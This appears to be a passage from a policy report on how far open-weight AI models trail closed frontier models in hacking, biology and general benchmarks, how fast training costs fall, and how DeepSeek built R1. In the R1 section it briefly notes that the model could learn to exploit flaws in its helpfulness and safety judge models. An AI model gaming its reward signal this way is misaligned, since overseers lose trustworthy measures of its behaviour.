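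K3 is surprisingly weak at hacking given its general scores. It was only 95 days behind on the index Raschka used, and it may beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on the outputs of Claude models, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests.

### Why the estimates differ

Even within hacking, the lag depends on the skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 lagged at turning vulnerabilities into attacks. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared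 with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in six hours it completed 130 tasks on a similar test while Mythos 5 completed 247. These are Z.ai's own figures, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its model's weaknesses.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on longer tasks, as GLM-5.2's two results in Britain suggest. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. There are few METR results for open-weight models. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* cites a horizon of 58 minutes for a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. That is about the same as the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the lag was between eight and nine months. This figure comes from one model under METR's older method and is not a reliable guide to the models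 of late 2026.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. They might train on problems that resemble the benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from the training data. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI checked with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Their scores were closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, at 75.3% and 87.1%.

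Some public tests have become too easy to separate the models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. An index that includes many such tests will make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Other problems make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI did not search for the prompts and settings that would bring out their best performance, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%. A determined attacker would have months to make improvements like this.

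Hosting can also distort test results. Researchers with private tests often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service and use other companies' servers instead, where faulty software can degrade a model's performance unnoticed. *How far behind are open models* warns that this may exaggerate the longer lag it finds on private benchmarks. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it avoided this problem by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

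The same study also has a statistical bias. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run, and researchers usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to get an early lucky run. The study's estimate of an eight-to-ten-month lag could therefore be too long, just as the four-to-six-month estimate from public tests could be too short.

Finally, every estimate here measures the lag from when a closed model becomes available, even though its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, then 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Measured from the end of training, the lag behind such a model would be nearly four months longer, less any time the open-weight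 developer held back its own model. Leading companies also keep some models private, which Epoch AI lists as one reason its estimate may be too low.

### Biology

No published estimate of the lag in biology is comparable to those for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but gives no separate figure for biology. Its source is a TechCrunch report about an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit.

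CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But the test measured only willingness and detail, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would have scored highly. General science tests are not much help either, since a model can choose the right answer to an exam question without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

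Regulators therefore cannot assume that the four-to-seven-month lag measured for hacking also applies to biological weapons. A single model's general and specialised abilities can differ widely, as Kimi K3 shows. For specialised biological tools there may be no lag, since developers publish many of them openly from the start.

### A constant lag can hide a widening gap

A lag measures time, while a gap measures how much better the leading model is. If F(t) is the best closed score at time t and open-weight models stay L months behind, the gap is

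F(t) − F(t − L).

If closed models improve by r points a month and open-weight models trail them by L months, the gap is r × L points. If r doubles while the lag stays at four months, the gap doubles.

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If the frontier gains 50 points a month and open-weight models are four months behind, the leader is 200 points ahead and its odds are about 3.2 times as good as theirs. If the frontier speeds up to 100 points a month, the same four-month lag gives the leader ten times their odds.

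Something like this may have happened in the second half of 2026. Raschka's dates and scores imply that the best closed score rose by less than 14 points between June 9 and the end of August. It then rose by more than 31 points by December 3, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. If a follower had stayed about three months behind throughout, its gap in points would have more than doubled.

Scores on Epoch's index have also risen quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23, 2026), and by November 11, Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The 8-point difference equals the average gap between open-weight and closed models that Epoch AI had measured that spring.

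The change in the gap over several years is harder to measure. Epoch's figures of 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026 can't be compared directly, because Epoch recalculates the scale as new results come in. The distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 was about 7 points on the October scale but is less than 3 on the May scale.

The time lag matters more for dangers that require only a fixed level of skill, while the capability gap matters more in contests between attackers and defenders.

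A past lag does not reliably predict the next one. Past lags were measured on scores that open-weight models have already matched, but a regulator wants to know how long those models will take to match today's leader. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

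## How fast does a given capability become cheaper to train?

A capability lag shows when the first follower caught up with a leader. How many others can do the same depends largely on what it costs to train such a model, and that cost falls for two reasons. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year, and the price of compute falls by a factor of p. If the first developer paid C₀, a developer starting t years later pays

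C₀ / (a·p)^t.

Pilz and colleagues report that training an image-recognition program to classify 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell about 200-fold in four years, so a·p was just under 4.

### A billion-dollar model three years later

The price of compute is the easier factor to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, so p is 1.49. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

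The efficiency factor, a, is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho guesses that it is about 10 and gives an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. With a at 10, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost

$1 billion / (10 × 1.49)^3 ≈ $300,000

three years later. If a is 5, the answer is $2.4 million, and if a is 20, it is $38,000. Halving or doubling a changes the three-year cost eightfold, because the error compounds every year. At the two ends of Ho's range, the cost is $38 million or $2,400. Only a well-funded company could afford the higher figure, but a hobbyist could afford the lower one.

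The formula covers only the computing for the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, and it assumes the follower knows the better methods. Ho also finds a sustained rate of 10 hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs are not very different.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

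*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard historical estimate. It fits a statistical model to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to a value of about 2.8 for a in the formula, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3.

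They assume that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that true growth might be up to nine times slower. The tests also measured how well a model predicts text, which is a different skill from writing software or planning an attack.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used broader evidence. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that a model's capability score S depends on its training compute F as follows:

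S = k log F + b.

Here k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They attributed to b any progress that growth in compute didn't explain. At fixed compute, scores rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so a was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family supplies k. The Llama 2 family gives a yearly factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Across all families, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

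A simpler method is to choose a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend line to their compute over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from a nonprofit that studies AI risk, does this for many levels and takes a weighted average of the slopes. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about 60 per year, halving every two months. Using the median slope instead gives a factor of 16 per year, according to Epoch AI's review.

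These lines often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 240-million-fold (5^12) reduction a year. Even so, the method comes closest to answering a regulator's question, because it tracks the least compute needed to reach a given capability. It also includes models that developers tuned to the benchmarks or trained on a stronger model's outputs. In the second case, it doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model.

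Some of the disagreement may arise because different followers have different methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 a year. But the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, needed 50 times less compute by the end than the first model to pass it. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. The numbers in the cost formula would therefore be very different for an average developer and the most efficient one.

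Other evidence points to the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a factor of about 4 a year, and an estimate of about 3 based on the prices of open models. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained five years later with the same amount of compute. The newer model scored much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a factor of 2 to 5.

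The table applies several of these rates, and one from the experiments described below, to the billion-dollar model. It keeps p at 1.49.

| Basis of the estimate | a, per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | $33 million |
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.83 | $13 million |
| Progress shared by the whole field, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | $7 million |
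| Combined benchmarks, leading models | 6 | $1.4 million |
| Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 | $300,000 |
| Cheapest model at each level, weighted average | 60 | $1,400 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The lower rates mostly describe pre-training with methods that many developers share, while the higher ones include more of the shortcuts available to a follower. For a capable follower, a value somewhat above 3 seems more plausible than one below 3, but there isn't enough evidence to determine whether it is 5 or 20.

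### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the historical gains in training efficiency. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of 10. By contrast, the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of about a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

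Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that would halve the compute needed for a run of 10^15 operations but divide it by 1,000 for a run of 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues found a real case by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

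They then extended the curves to the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The Transformer and the balancing rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

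Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same 11 years may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is less than the gain from better chips. But 10^16 FLOP costs perhaps ten cents. A company with $10 million can buy around 10^24 FLOP, well inside the range where the estimated gains are large. The dependence on scale is therefore a much smaller handicap for companies that train competitive open-weight models than for hobbyists, for whom it is serious.

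The starting point matters more for predictions, because a follower cannot save compute by switching to the Transformer if the leader already used one. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when researchers compare a series of ever larger models of this kind with LSTMs, but the advantage stays at a factor of 2 when they compare the same models with ordinary Transformers. A rate measured against the designs of 2012 may therefore exaggerate how quickly a capability from 2026 will become cheaper.

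Yet reaching a fixed score did become much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, when nearly everyone already used Transformers. Better data probably explains much of this. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers gained more from cleaner, better-chosen and artificially generated training text than from new algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by updating the model and its data separately. They updated the model from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model. They updated the data from a 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to a much larger 2025 collection, filtered by a trained classifier to remove less useful pages. The newer data brought most of the improvement, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude from this that work on models was much less important.

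Both of those collections are public, so any developer can benefit from them, but the leading companies' best data is private. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A small developer with the same chips and algorithms would still have to buy, recreate or copy that data.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Most of the estimates describe pre-training well but are poor on post-training. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model improved because of a better method or just more of this training. The best guess of a factor of 10 a year is partly meant to allow for what the data leaves out.

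Reinforcement learning may also produce sudden gains that an annual rate describes poorly. An August 2025 study by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. On science and mathematics tests, the gain was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute. A follower that learns such a method gets the tenfold gain at once, but cannot expect another the next year.

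The method also needs a good starting model, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because better data had made them good enough to earn some reward. So the cost of adding a reasoning ability depends heavily on whether a developer already has a strong base model or must train one first.

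What a model can do depends partly on inference, the computing it does each time someone uses it. A model that fails when it answers immediately may succeed if it can reason for an hour or try a hundred times, so the phrase "a given capability" is ambiguous. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a simple rule in which halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Under that rule, a developer could cut a $1 billion training run to $100 million if users paid ten times as much for each answer.

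Using extra inference to make up for less training would be poor value for a company with millions of customers, but a criminal who needs a model to complete one task might hardly notice the extra cost. Rare but dangerous uses can therefore become affordable faster than the fall in training costs suggests. However, Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that extra inference brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, so a weak model cannot complete a very long task just by using more inference.

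### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues' example, in which a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual reach Capability X one after another, follows from a simple formal model. A budget of i dollars buys H(i) operations, and a training run of that size produces a model with performance

A(H(i)).

H improves as chips get better, and A improves as methods do. These improvements lower the budget needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also raise the performance a given budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect. With a at 10 and p at 1.49, last year's capability costs about a fifteenth as much this year, and a developer who spends the same as last year has the equivalent of 15 times as much compute.

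The largest investor meets each new capability first, and the others wait until its price falls to what they can pay. For a developer with a budget of B dollars, the wait in years is

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(a·p).

If the capability first costs $1 billion to train, a company with $10 million waits 1.7 years to afford it when a is 10, and 3.1 years when a is 3. An individual with $10,000 waits 4.3 and 7.7 years, respectively. These waits vary much less than the three-year costs did. Across Ho's whole range for a, from 2 to 50, the company waits between 1.1 and 4.2 years. A regulator can therefore roughly plan for when mid-sized companies will be able to train the capability, even without knowing what a run will cost in a particular year.

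Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that efficiency improvements reach everyone equally, that developers can use only the models they train themselves, and that there is enough training data. They then relax these assumptions.

Leading developers spend more every year, which extends their lead in performance but does not stop others from reaching older capabilities just as soon. Followers who raise their own budgets reach those capabilities sooner than the formula predicts. Those who can download a leader's weights or train on its outputs do not have to wait for training costs to fall.

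Secret methods keep training more expensive for followers. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If followers get only the field's shared progress of about 3.5-fold a year, the billion-dollar model costs them $7 million after three years instead of $300,000. Such secrets clearly exist, since Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as a typical small developer. But the advantage was greatest among smaller models. At the frontier, greater compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance, so the leaders seem to owe their position more to spending than to hidden techniques.

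Two models from the same company could also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, even after allowing for their release dates. A follower's costs therefore depend partly on which of its experiments happen to work.

When performance has a ceiling, as in chess, followers can catch up. Even then, a very small lead can remain valuable if rivals compete directly. In financial trading, for example, being slightly faster than a rival may bring most of the profit.

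Returns can also flatten before a model reaches any ceiling. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that a shortage of good text might soon limit what companies could gain from larger pre-training runs. If leading companies could no longer pull ahead by spending more, rivals could catch up more easily. So far, other methods seem to have more than made up for any slowdown. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

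### Do diminishing returns bring small developers level?

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead unless something limits their progress. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that the ordinary mathematics of training already does so. Their "meek" models are those of developers whose budgets never grow. The argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. With training compute F, the loss is approximately

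L = 1070 F^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, because text is never perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what remains above 1.7, so the improvements keep getting smaller.

Now suppose a leader and a small developer both start with $1,000, or about 10^20 FLOP. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8 for both of them, and the leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. If s is that growth in spending and F₀ is the starting compute, the gap in loss after t years is

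1070 F₀^(−0.155) × [(a·p)^(−0.155t) − (a·p·s)^(−0.155t)].

With these numbers, the gap grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is using 70 times as much compute. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader has more than 300,000 times as much compute by then, and to about 0.01 after 20 years. The timing depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years.

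Models with a small gap in loss might still differ greatly in ability. Only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns to add may hardly improve its average loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson therefore repeat the calculation for scores on a general-knowledge test. The gap in scores again grows and then shrinks, but it lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

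Small differences in reliability can be important in long tasks. According to Fogelson and colleagues' later calculation, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If this reduces the chance of failure at each step from 2% to 1%, someone who needs a single answer would barely notice. But in a task of 100 steps that all have to succeed, the better model would finish 37% of the time and the other only 13%.

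A developer's time lag can also grow while its performance converges with the leader's. Using slightly different growth rates, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that a developer on a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed. After ten years, it is where the leader was after five and a half, a lag of four and a half years. On a test that both models nearly ace, that lag makes little difference to their scores. The best open-weight models have stayed only months behind, so besides using better chips and shared methods, their developers must be increasing their spending or learning from the leaders in other ways.

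Evidence for the convergence itself is thin. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models on a leaderboard. That comparison is based on the price of using models rather than the cost of training them, and running costs have fallen even faster than training costs. When they used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

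Their calculation also assumes that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning and artificial data could break this assumption, since a model can then practise skills that the text doesn't demonstrate. Leading companies now use both heavily. A limit on how well a model can predict human writing is weak evidence of how far such training can take it, so the leaders may keep finding new capabilities for longer than the theory suggests, while the older ones continue to get cheaper.

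## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show?

DeepSeek-R1 is an unusually well-documented case of one developer reproducing another's new capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as OpenAI's full o1 model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it trained them. On the index Raschka used, R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview.

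The release caused alarm. By January 27, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) traces the alarm to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending to train its previous model, V3, and the low price it charged for R1.

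### What each side should have expected

If only a few companies can hold a new capability for long, a follower should have needed a year or more, or a budget like OpenAI's, to reproduce o1. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that reproducing a new result commonly took one to two years. The follower should also have been one of the rich companies that regulators already knew about, and the lag should have grown afterwards as OpenAI spent more on reasoning.

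If the assumption is wrong, a little-known firm should have managed it within months on a small budget. Others should soon have done the same, and the followers should have kept up.

On timing, the sceptics were right. The other predictions depend on how DeepSeek made R1, what it really cost and what happened next.

### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The 6ND formula gives an estimate of about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for this training. The finished V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, and much of the saving in chip time came from careful engineering, such as doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and having chips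 exchange data while they were still calculating.

Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company turned this base model into a reasoning model. Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. The researchers first trained an experimental variant, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check, but no examples of good reasoning.

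For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. If r_i is the reward for answer i, the training algorithm calculates that answer's "advantage" over the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

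R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users. Epoch AI suggests one motive was that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning on such reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. But a developer that trains on checkable answers doesn't need to see a rival's reasoning, so hiding it offered less protection than OpenAI may have hoped.

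The method worked poorly without a strong base model. When the team tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the models repeated themselves and barely improved on AIME, a math competition. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Epoch AI concludes that most of the difficulty was in building a base model as good as V3.

The method also needs tasks with answers that a program can check. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs for this reason, and had done little training on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. Dangerous skills probably also differ in how easily a program can check them. A program can quickly check whether an attack on a computer works, but not whether a laboratory procedure does, so the method may spread hacking skills sooner than biological ones.

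R1-Zero was awkward to use. It was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese and followed instructions poorly. To make R1, the team returned to V3-Base and used four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, which human annotators and V3 had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's outputs.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
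3. They fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions from the second stage's model, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other ordinary tasks.
4. They finished with reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with ratings from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. They used these ratings only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 could learn to exploit the judges' flaws.

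DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Even the smallest fine-tuned model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

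This second step of diffusion was cheap. The team trained on the examples, about 4.3 billion tokens, two or three times. By the 6ND formula, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took around 2×10^21 FLOP, which would cost $3,000 to $4,000 at V3's cost per operation. This excludes the cost of training the Qwen model and R1, but both were free to download.

### R1's scores beside o1's

The table gives results from Guo and colleagues. DeepSeek's researchers could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so the o1 figures are those OpenAI reported for its December 17, 2024 version.

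| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing real software | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
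| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI counted 11 measures on which DeepSeek reported results for both R1 and o1, and o1 scored higher on six. Two of those six came from the same programming contests, with one given as a percentile and the other as a rating. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish comparisons that make them look good.

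DeepSeek had filtered the tests out of its training data, but it could not rule out that paraphrased questions remained. The 2025 AIME was a cleaner test because its problems were new. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 to o1's 12.0, so it had not simply memorised old problems. The day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter that it was a true replication of o1 (Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*).

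R1 was further behind on other measures of progress. Based on V3, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. OpenAI had also already announced o3, which had much better results than o1 or R1.

### What the cost figures leave out

DeepSeek published separate cost figures for V3 and R1. The V3 figure is $5.576 million. The R1 figure, which the company did not publish until September 2025, is $294,000. Both are based on a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800.

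| Work | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The total is $5.87 million, and the numbers are believable for what they cover. Epoch AI calculated that V3's training run used its chips at only about 23% of their peak speed, so the reported time was, if anything, long for a model of that design. Before DeepSeek published a figure for R1's additional training, Epoch AI guessed that it cost about $1 million.

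The totals leave out nearly everything that came before the successful runs. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and all experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The R1 figure excludes the training of V3-Base and preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used a different type of chip. Neither includes salaries. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the staff at about 150 and report alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. They also report that a team spent several months developing V3's memory-saving attention method.

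The largest omission is the chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it in 2023. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* valued that many chips at about $1 billion. These estimates are uncertain, and Amodei relied on the same reports about the number of chips. If they are roughly right, V3's training run used only about 4% of the available chips.

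Amodei also objected to comparing V3's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend, because the first figure covers one training run and the second covers whole businesses. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. By that estimate, V3 was several times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not hundreds of times cheaper.

R1's low price also misled people. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI thought most of the difference was OpenAI's profit margin.

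The cost that matters to a regulator depends on where a developer trying to catch up starts. Repeating all of DeepSeek's work might have cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. After January 2025, a team could download V3-Base, follow the published method and try to match R1's abilities with a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, plus the cost of any mistakes.

### Rival explanations

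Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, argued that R1 challenged the belief that leading AI work needs resources only well-funded Western companies have. The evidence for this is that DeepSeek was less than two years old, had a small staff and was outside the group of companies American regulators were watching. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently.

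Amodei thought V3's cost was on trend. If training costs fall by a factor of about 4 a year, a model as good as the American ones should have cost a quarter to a third as much by then. He judged V3 worse by a factor of about 2 in compute, so the expected cost was about an eighth of theirs. If an American model cost $30 million, as an example of "a few tens of millions", V3 should have cost $3.75 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. Amodei thought the unusual part was that a Chinese company had got there first.

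Amodei separately explained how quickly R1 had arrived by saying that companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, so an extra million dollars still bought huge gains. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 fits that account well. Amodei called this early stage a temporary "crossover point" and predicted that far fewer companies would be able to make good reasoning models once the leaders scaled up.

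In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang also found the costs unsurprising. They saw DeepSeek's progress as an example of the access effect, and expected companies with larger clusters to gain from the performance effect. They expected capabilities to spread whatever governments did, and wanted chip controls to buy time for stronger defences.

They also stressed that DeepSeek had acquired its chips under looser rules. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American controls of October 2022 and could legally export it to China for another year. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) similarly credits well-timed purchases, in-house skill and many small improvements rather than any single breakthrough.

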